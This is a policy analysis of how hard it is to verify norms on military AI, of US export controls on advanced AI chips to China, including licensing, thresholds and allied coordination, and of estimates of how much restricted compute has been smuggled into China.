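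Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Compliance would be hard to check even under a binding protocol.

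### Why compliance is harder to check

Suppose an outsider wants to check one modest promise in the Declaration, that personnel take "appropriate care" when they use AI in weapons.

Before outsiders can apply norms or controls to military AI developers, they have to learn which weapons contain AI, and armed forces often keep this secret. Even in China's public procurement data, some buyers' names are withheld, which generally means the buyer is a sensitive state body.

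It helps to know who built a military AI system, because suppliers leave traces in company registers and job advertisements. But the supplier may be a civilian firm that nobody associates with the military. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in 2023 and 2024. It identified 1,560 winning organisations, an average of fewer than two notices each. A watch list of large defence companies would miss many of these suppliers. If a military unit downloads and adapts an open-weight model, even the model's developer may not know that the military is using it.

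The outsider also needs test results and operating records. The Declaration requires systems to be auditable, but only by each state's own "relevant defense personnel". Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but the Declaration sets no date or format, so each state decides what is appropriate.

The same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software settings, and footage of the strike may look the same either way. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how involved humans were in an attack.

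Neither the Declaration nor the REAIM documents set up a body to hear complaints. A state that breaks its commitments is unlikely to be exposed, and if it is, it has no customers to lose, though it may lose some trust among allies.

### Whether training, doctrine and weapons reviews carry the norms

Defenders can answer that such statements are meant to work through the written instructions that armed forces follow, not through outside checks. If a general staff copies a principle into its doctrine or rules of engagement, a soldier who ignores it can face discipline, even though the state's original promise had no legal force. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, add that militaries want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. They think REAIM could spread good practice among middle powers and developing countries without the United States or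 China.

The argument is most convincing for training. Commanders benefit from operators who know when a system is likely to fail, so keeping the promise serves the military's own interest. But many forces would have trained their operators anyway for that reason, so the statement may add little by Downs and colleagues' test of depth. Its effect is probably largest in smaller forces that have no AI policy yet and can copy one.

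Military doctrine can cover harder choices, such as when a person must approve a strike. But approval takes time, so a state that fears a faster enemy has a reason to rewrite its doctrine. A government that has endorsed a statement of norms can do this without telling the other endorsers.

In a weapons review, a state's lawyers examine whether its forces can use a new weapon lawfully. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct these reviews but does not require them to publish the reviews. AI makes the reviews harder because an update can change how a system behaves after the lawyers have approved it. To address this, the Declaration asks states to monitor systems that keep learning, and REAIM ties each system to the uses for which the state has tested it. An outsider could not tell a ministry that conscientiously follows both from one that approves everything.

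Procurement offers a better test, because many tenders are public and REAIM asks states to require testing in their procurement processes. Suppose the share of military AI tenders requiring independent testing rose from 20% before the summit to 50% two years later in endorsing states, and from 20% to 40% in similar states that did not endorse. The statement might then explain about 10 points of the 30-point rise in endorsing states. It might explain less, since states that already planned more testing would have been more willing to sign. Without such a comparison, new training courses and manuals in an endorsing state are weak evidence that the statement changed anything.

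### US controls on military buyers

Export controls can single out military buyers. Section 744.21 of the EAR, the military end-use and end-user rule, covers sales to China and a few other countries. Military end users include the armed services, national police and intelligence agencies, and anyone whose work supports military end uses. Military end use means building a product into a military item, or helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain one. For China, the rule applies to a list of less sensitive goods, including some ordinary electronics and computers, that a civilian buyer could usually get without a licence.

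The seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly, that the goods are meant, even in part, for a military end use or end user. BIS can also require a licence regardless of what the seller knows, either by naming the buyer on its non-exhaustive list of military end users or by notifying the seller directly that certain sales need one. In August 2022, it notified Nvidia that exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia needed licences, citing the risk of military use.

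Suppose an American distributor sells a computer covered by the rule to four Chinese buyers:

| Buyer | What the distributor knows | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | Nothing that suggests military work | No |
| A radar maker on no US list | The order mentions a naval radar | Yes, because of what it knows |
| A university on the Entity List | Only the name | Generally yes, whatever the use |
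| A reseller that will win an army tender next month | Nothing that suggests this | No |

In the last case, the computer may still reach the army. The reseller would need a US licence to pass it on, but BIS has little power over a small company that operates only in China.

Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a licence regardless of the buyer, so BIS mostly considers military use when it decides whether to grant the licence and on what conditions. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some H200 exports case by case. Sellers must have safeguards to stop military end users and companies on the Entity List from using the chips remotely, according to the Reuters investigation *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (AsiaOne, 2026).

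The investigation shows how a listed buyer can still obtain chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month rental contracts for servers with eight H200s each. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan. In October the university bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan from a little-known Chinese supplier. Renting at least eight chips for seven months cost about half as much as buying two. The records contain little information about where the chips came from. The rental contracts were awarded in the same month the new licensing policy began, so the rented chips probably entered China some other way.

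### What procurement records show

Much of the public evidence on the PLA's use of American chips comes from its own purchasing notices. A request for proposal shows that a unit wanted something, and an award notice shows that it chose a supplier, but neither proves that the goods arrived. Counts of notices can therefore overstate what the PLA has. They can also understate it, because secret purchases don't appear in them.

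Researchers at CSET have read thousands of these notices. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to do research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An earlier notice asked to rent computing time on older Nvidia chips.

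The largest count comes from *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records, over 540 of which name a particular chip model. The A100 appears in 177 and the H100 in 58. Some of the A100 records may predate the October 2022 ban. The H100 records are stronger evidence because that chip reached the market at about the time the controls began. WireScreen also found failed tenders, supplier shortages and higher costs, so the controls had some effect.

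The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) reported that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese partners listed on Nvidia's website had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List for their military ties. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traces the routes used to obtain restricted chips, which include university purchases.

| Review | Sample | Period | Main limit |
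|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related PLA notices | 2023–2026 | Cannot show how much American hardware the PLA uses |
| WireScreen | Over 3,800 military and government records | 2019–2025 | Includes purchases that may have failed |
| The Wire China | Awards to Nvidia's Chinese partners | 2022–July 2026 | Not every deal involved Nvidia products |
| Reuters, in AsiaOne | 26 procurement and corporate records | 2026 | Too few to show how common such purchases are |

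These reviews are not fully independent, because The Wire China used WireScreen's database and the *New York Times* report of June 2026 on the PLA's Nvidia purchases described WireScreen's study. CSET's separate collection supports the same basic finding that PLA units kept asking for restricted chips.

The quantities are harder to establish. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that many records concern a single server with eight chips. The largest contract WireScreen identified was for a cluster of 474 machines at about 396 million yuan, or roughly 835,000 yuan per machine. Northwestern Polytechnical paid slightly more than that per-machine price for two H200s, so the machines in the cluster probably did not hold eight top-end chips each.

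Evidence on open-weight models is newer. McFaul and Bresnick describe PLA requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, command groups of unmanned vehicles and support "psychological attack" systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents in six months of 2025 requesting tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, whose own investigation appeared in BusinessWorld, could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. A request for a DeepSeek tool doesn't show that DeepSeek supplied it or knew about it.

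### Replies from the companies and Beijing

Nvidia told The Wire China that any company can join its partner network and that joining does not mean receiving its products, but it did not answer questions about how it vets partners. It also argues that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use", and that a few dozen second-hand processors could not power advanced military AI. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that security concerns meant the PLA could not rely on American chips. Beijing's push for domestic technology gives that argument some support, and many of the notices CSET collected require Chinese products. But according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that Chinese chips still trail and that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's.

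In 2025, DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use of AI, and Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips. Northwestern Polytechnical did not respond in 2026. A spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in Washington told The Wire China that the United States uses national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies unfairly, and that China supports lawful business cooperation.

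Nvidia is right that a few dozen chips cannot train a leading model, but a military unit can download one that a civilian laboratory has trained. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it, and an eight-chip server has ample memory left over to run it. To prevent this, a control on military buyers would have to stop very small purchases. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the United States should also restrict computing power for China's civilian laboratories, because slowing their progress would hold back the PLA too. Their reasoning partly supports Beijing's complaint, since it would justify restricting a company that has never sold anything to the military.

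## Designing an export restriction

If a purchase of two chips can matter to a foreign army, an export restriction has to cover almost every buyer in that country, which hurts civilian buyers and the exporting country's own firms. The restriction's designer has to choose which item to control, how powerful it must be before a sale needs a licence, which sales to cover and which other governments to involve.

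### What to control

A control on finished chips works quickly, because a developer that can't buy chips this year has less compute this year. But chips are small and valuable, and they keep working for years wherever they end up.

Chipmaking equipment is much harder to divert than chips. The machines that print the finest circuits are about the size of a bus, need regular servicing and come from a single company, ASML, in the Netherlands. BIS revised its limits on equipment in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). These limits take years to have their full effect because a factory can keep using the machines it already has. It can also make fairly advanced chips on older machines, though at a higher cost and with more waste.

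An export restriction can also cover memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it. BIS restricted exports of this memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Unlike a control on finished chips, this control also limits the processors that China designs and makes at home.

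A government can also restrict what foundries make for foreign designers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, says that the foundry TSMC produced nearly three million chips for a shell company acting for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei's flagship processor, the Ascend 910C, joins two such chips, so three million would be enough for about 1.5 million processors. BIS's later checks on foundries also affect friendly countries. The law firm Holland & Knight says that under the November 2026 rule, Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

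| Controlled item | Where most suppliers are | When the effect shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | United States (design), Taiwan (manufacture) | Within months | Easy to move and resell |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | After several years | Installed machines keep working |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | When stockpiles run down | Chinese firms are learning to make it |
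| Foundry services | Taiwan, South Korea | Within months | The foundry may not know who owns the designer |

### Where to set the threshold

Chip designers build products to fit under a threshold. BIS's first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as its best chips but had slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, half the main threshold of 4,800. Its memory, which TPP doesn't measure, was faster than the H100's. The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

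All of these sales were lawful when Nvidia made them, so a new product just below the limit suggests that the threshold covers the wrong property or too few properties. Limiting a second property makes it harder to redesign a chip to avoid the restriction. In January 2026, for example, BIS limited its new case-by-case review for China to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is below both limits, but the B200's TPP is far too high.

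The designer also has to decide whether the threshold should change over time. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November rule did not change the technical parameters. The threshold of 4,800 is therefore still just below the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, and covers more of the market each year. A fixed threshold suits a government that wants to keep a country below a set level of capability, but one that only wants to stay ahead could raise the threshold as its own chips improve. The decision to sell H200s but not B200s roughly follows the second approach.

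### Destination, user or use

The United States combines controls by destination, user and use. It restricts chips for China by destination and chips for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere by user. The November rule added a control by use on foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to such companies. It also extended the destination licences to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers chips sent there more likely than usual to be diverted.

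A destination licence lets BIS investigate before the chips leave, even when the seller has noticed nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, which gives governments in the region a reason to improve both. BIS has also warned that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

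The rule largely burdens honest buyers. It excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to monthly reports to BIS, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Local telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips are not excluded. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says he expects months of delay for new projects with Chinese links, and that lenders will wait if nobody can say when the chips will arrive. Firms that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected, so the rule may push local customers towards American providers.

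Sales figures don't reliably show where such a licence is needed. Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Some may have been diverted, but companies can also have ordinary reasons to buy through a regional office. Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against firms that use it to circumvent them and will help American officials make checks.

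### What the rule means for the United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule added a sixth country. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while Jones Day and Morrison Foerster list only the other five, as does BIS's summary of the rule.

In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries but kept the existing licence requirement for advanced chips (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). It exempted UAE government agencies, two local AI companies, and certain American AI companies with their subsidiaries. The two local companies have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

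The disagreement probably comes from how BIS wrote the July requirement. It was based on a worldwide licence requirement that BIS enforced only for some destinations. The November rule abolished that worldwide requirement, so BIS would have needed new wording to keep the UAE covered, and Holland & Knight appears to have counted that wording as a new restriction. Either way, an exporter needs a licence to sell the chips to the UAE unless BIS has approved everyone who will receive or use them.

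| Buyer of an H200 server | Licence needed for the destination? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian telecoms company | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of any American company | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
| UAE government ministry | No |
| UAE subsidiary of an American company that BIS has not approved | Yes |

A buyer that avoids the destination requirement can still need a licence because of who it is or how it will use the chips.

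### When embargoes bind

Other suppliers can make any of these choices ineffective. Research on embargoes distinguishes whether the target gets fewer weapons from whether it changes its conduct. A 2007 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Uppsala University, *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, found that targets' conduct improved in about a quarter of the cases it examined, and in close to half of those where UN peacekeepers were present. Peacekeepers can watch for deliveries, but the UN also tends to send them where the parties have already agreed to stop fighting, so their presence may not explain the whole difference.

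The evidence on supply is more encouraging. Jennifer Erickson's *Stopping the Legal Flow of Weapons* (2013) studied arms transfers from 1981 to 2004 and found that governments, on average, reduced their own sales to countries they had embargoed. An embargo can therefore restrain the states that join it even if the target finds other sellers. Advanced chips should be easier to restrict than rifles because only a few companies can make them. Chip controls also succeed if Chinese developers have less compute than they would have had otherwise, even if the controls don't persuade Beijing of anything.

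The closest historical parallel is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to Communist countries from 1950 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty. Its members agreed on lists of goods and enforced them under their own laws, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

The veto helped when members agreed on the purpose. In the 1950s, the United States insisted on stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain thought this was pointless, since China could get the goods through the Soviet Union, and abandoned the stricter list in 1957. In *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno argues that allies' discipline also depended on how the United States behaved. During the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, and its allies saw less reason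 to turn down their own sales.

Pressure on allies sometimes backfired. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment based on American technology to a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies against the order, and the administration withdrew it within five months. Enforcement was uneven. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sales became public only in 1987. CoCom was most effective when its list was short and clearly military, when its members made most of the listed goods, and when the United States accepted the limits it asked of others.

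### Why Wassenaar is a soft instrument

After dissolving CoCom, its members joined Russia and other states in setting up the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. Its 42 member states maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Each state decides for itself which exports to license, and no member can veto another's sale. If a member approves a sale of the more sensitive dual-use goods that another member has recently refused, it is expected to tell the others, but it may do so after granting the licence.

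The Wassenaar Arrangement is very precise, with hundreds of pages of technical limits, but it creates almost no legal obligation and gives no outside body power to settle disputes. Its lists become binding when governments write them into law, as the European Union does. Even then, two exporters in different countries can get opposite answers about selling to the same customer while working from identical lists.

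Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree unanimously to change its control lists, so Russia can block additions. China isn't a member. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting some new parallel controls outside the Arrangement. The US government still uses membership as a rough measure of trust. According to the Federal Register, one of its groups of favoured countries consists of all Wassenaar members except Malta, Russia and Ukraine.

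### Bringing in allies and transit countries

The Pax Silica declaration, also non-binding, is a newer attempt to align countries' policies. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed it in December 2025, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined within a few months. Signatories promise to cooperate on supply chains from minerals to AI data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration has no list of controlled goods and no licensing rule. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but didn't sign, although its chipmaking equipment matters more than almost anything the signatories could restrict.

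Signing the declaration has not earned countries automatic trust. Singapore was among the first signatories, but less than a year later BIS required licences for chips going there. The UAE has also signed, but most private buyers there still need a licence. The declaration may make consultations easier, but a government that wants freer access to chips has more to gain from showing BIS how it tracks them.

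Congress is considering a tougher approach to allies in the MATCH Act. According to Mondaq, the bill would apply American controls on chipmaking equipment to companies in allied countries that don't adopt those controls themselves. American toolmakers have a fair complaint when a Dutch or Japanese rival can make a sale that they can't. Washington also has more leverage than in 1982, because many foreign machines depend on American parts and software. But allied governments could object as they did over the pipeline, and foreign toolmakers would have a reason to replace the American parts. The threat is most likely to work if the allies already mostly share the aim and mainly fear losing business to each other.

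### How licences change a restriction

A government can also change a control's effect without changing its scope, by granting licences more or less readily. The H200 needed a licence for export to China before December 2025 and still needs one, but BIS now judges applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), American customers must not face shortages, and production for China must not use foundry capacity needed for American orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. That cap is easy to calculate from a seller's accounts, but the safeguards against unauthorised remote use are harder to check because only the buyer can see who logs in.

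The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the chips first enter the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and only then go to China. They may take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, the tariff is $7,500, so 100,000 chips would bring in $750 million. The government therefore loses revenue each time it refuses a licence, which gives an agency that is supposed to judge security risks an awkward incentive to approve exports.

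Congress has since disclosed the scale of the approvals. The source is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a release of 19 November. Mast, a Republican, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing information that BIS normally keeps confidential. The often-quoted "nearly 900,000" chips is a rounding of the committee's figure of 879,000, approved for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. The companies had sought 3.4 million, so BIS approved about 26%. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* gives the numbers for four buyers:

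| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | Under 1% |
| All others | 607,000 | 69% |

The Pentagon lists all four among companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, called their share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risk. The department replied that its January rule added significant security requirements.

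The figure counts chips approved for export, and far fewer had arrived. Outlook India reported that none had been delivered by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that "very few" had shipped, according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The cap could also have limited deliveries. If all 879,000 chips were H200s, Nvidia could not have shipped the last of them until its American customers had received about 1.76 million. An estimate of China's compute that includes all the approved chips will therefore be much too high.

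Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a hearing in January that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026), the bill would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, and would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for at least two years. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post complaining that the bill would handicap President Trump in dealing with China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*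 (2026).

Senators later added versions of the Overwatch and MATCH bills to their annual defence bill. Congress could still remove them before the bill becomes law, as it did with another chip provision in the previous year's bill. Congressional review would make it harder for a president to loosen a control quietly, but it would also delay harmless sales.

### Whether controls slow China or speed up its chip industry

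Supporters of controls point to the shortage of Chinese chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026. Each has roughly 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so the planned output equals about 480,000 H100s. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have equaled at least 879,000 H100s, nearly twice as many. This comparison uses Huawei's planned output rather than its actual production, but it shows how much a change in licensing could add to China's supply. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money.

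Critics reply that controls have given Huawei a protected market. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese customers who would have bought from Nvidia now fund Huawei's research through their purchases and write their software for Huawei's chips. On this view, the United States gains a few years of advantage and then faces a competitor it can no longer restrict. Beijing can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 with limits on rare-earth exports, and it is drafting export controls on AI.

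The Chinese government's conduct weakens the claim that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. In 2025 China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, and officials told state-funded data centres to use domestic processors. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told Nvidia's H200 chip was not permitted. Some purchases later went ahead, but Chinese buyers have needed their own government's tolerance as well as an American licence. China also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first American AI chip controls. The controls probably strengthened that policy, but lifting them would be unlikely to end it.

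The gap between Chinese and American models is weaker evidence about whether export controls work than either critics or supporters suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that from 2023 to 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. Critics say so small a gap shows that controls failed, while supporters answer that there might be no gap without them. Chinese developers can also learn from published research, distil American models and use diverted chips, all of which narrow the gap without any licensed sale. The gap also doesn't measure how widely developers can deploy their models, since one with enough compute to train an excellent model may still lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of users.

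The two cases differ most on whether demand or manufacturing limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei sells every processor it can make, extra American chips add to China's total and take little from Huawei. If it has unsold processors, American chips partly replace them. Suppose BIS licenses N chips, all of them arrive, and each displaces a fraction d of an equally powerful Chinese chip. China's net gain is then

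N × (1 − d)

If 500,000 chips are sold and d is 0.1, China gains 450,000. If d is 0.8, it gains 100,000 and Huawei loses 400,000 sales. Kessler's estimate and the dependence on foreign memory suggest that manufacturing has been the tighter limit and that d has therefore been low. The controls on equipment and memory help keep d low by stopping Huawei from using its protected market to make more chips. Unsold Huawei processors, falling prices or shorter delivery times would be signs that d was rising and that the case for selling had become stronger.

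## Estimating how much computing power a developer has

How much a licensed chip adds to China's supply depends on how much computing power Chinese developers already have. Outsiders cannot count that directly, so a government has to estimate it to judge an export control, set a cap or check a developer's own report. Analysts have four main methods, which measure different things.

| Method | What it estimates | Assumption that matters most |
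|---|---|---|
| Model of smuggling | Restricted chips moved into a country | The share of smuggling that has come to light |
| Comparison of trade records | The value of goods missing from one country's books | That the missing goods are AI servers |
| National total | The compute available to all of a country's developers | How busy the chips are, or how many are rented abroad |
| Traces in published weights | The type of chip behind one model | That the chip which set the starting values also did the training |

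None of them gives any one developer's total computing power. At best, an outsider can calculate how many chips a particular model must have needed.

### Modelling what smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calculated this total in two ways, by tracking chips out of the legal supply chain (diversion) and by examining the market for them inside China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

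Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list twelve alleged cases of chip diversion in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, one involving servers made by Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power.

Epoch AI then adjusted the list. It counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case, because prosecutors have specified only $510 million worth as having gone to China. For Megaspeed, it counted between zero and 50,000 chips. It subtracted about a fifth for inaccurate reporting, then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that about 25% has been detected.

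Each of these inputs is a range, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The median estimate for diversion was about 530,000.

A rough hand calculation shows that the estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling that has been detected. With the two large cases set at the middle of their ranges, the list totals about 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after removing a fifth. The estimated total is then about 610,000 if a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, 1.5 million if a tenth has, and 255,000 if 60% has. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its detection range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote, a difference that changes the low end of the estimate by about 65,000.

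Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the rates it estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that catching a repeat chip smuggler also exposes earlier sales, as happens with fraud but less so with drug smuggling. The comparison is imperfect because many of the companies that move chips operate where American authorities have little power to investigate.

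The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers in the months of 2025 when the H20 was banned, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without going through the market. The median estimate was about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

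Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both sets of results have a long upper tail and averaging pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified if the errors in the two calculations are independent. However, five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale calculation, and both calculations depend on a small number of press investigations. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

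Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 if the median estimate is right, and more than half if the top of the range is right. Neither figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Keeping chips and H100-equivalents apart

The main earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Their median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but they thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts buy in bulk and send part of each order on to China. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.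 The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

It would be easy to conclude that the estimate grew almost fivefold in a year. But Grunewald and Fist counted chips in 2024 only, while Epoch AI's headline covers everything up to the end of 2025 and measures computing power. Epoch AI has converted the main estimates into both units, including one for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy:

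| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The 2024 estimates are well within each other's ranges when compared in the same units. The number of H100-equivalents for 2024 is lower than the number of chips because some of the chips were A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing power. For 2025, the number of H100-equivalents is higher than the number of chips because smugglers had begun to move B200s, which each have more than twice an H100's computing power.

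Even specialists mix up chip counts and H100-equivalents. Zakaria's tally in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, reasoning that smugglers prefer the best chips. That is over a third more than Epoch AI's conversion. Press figures can be off by much more. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled in those two years is 466,000, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million.

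A newer allegation can help test the model. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that The Information alleged that one network, which it linked to Megaspeed, helped move around 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. Reuters could not verify this. The model's median of 660,000 already allows for undetected cases, so the 240,000 should not be added to it. But if the allegation is accurate and most of the shipments happened before 2026, the known cases alone total roughly half a million H100-equivalents. Then either far more than a quarter of smuggling has been detected, or the total was well above 660,000. If new cases keep using up the model's allowance for undetected smuggling, the model is failing.

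### Comparing two countries' trade records

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in official statistics, as an export and as an import. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares these records for servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

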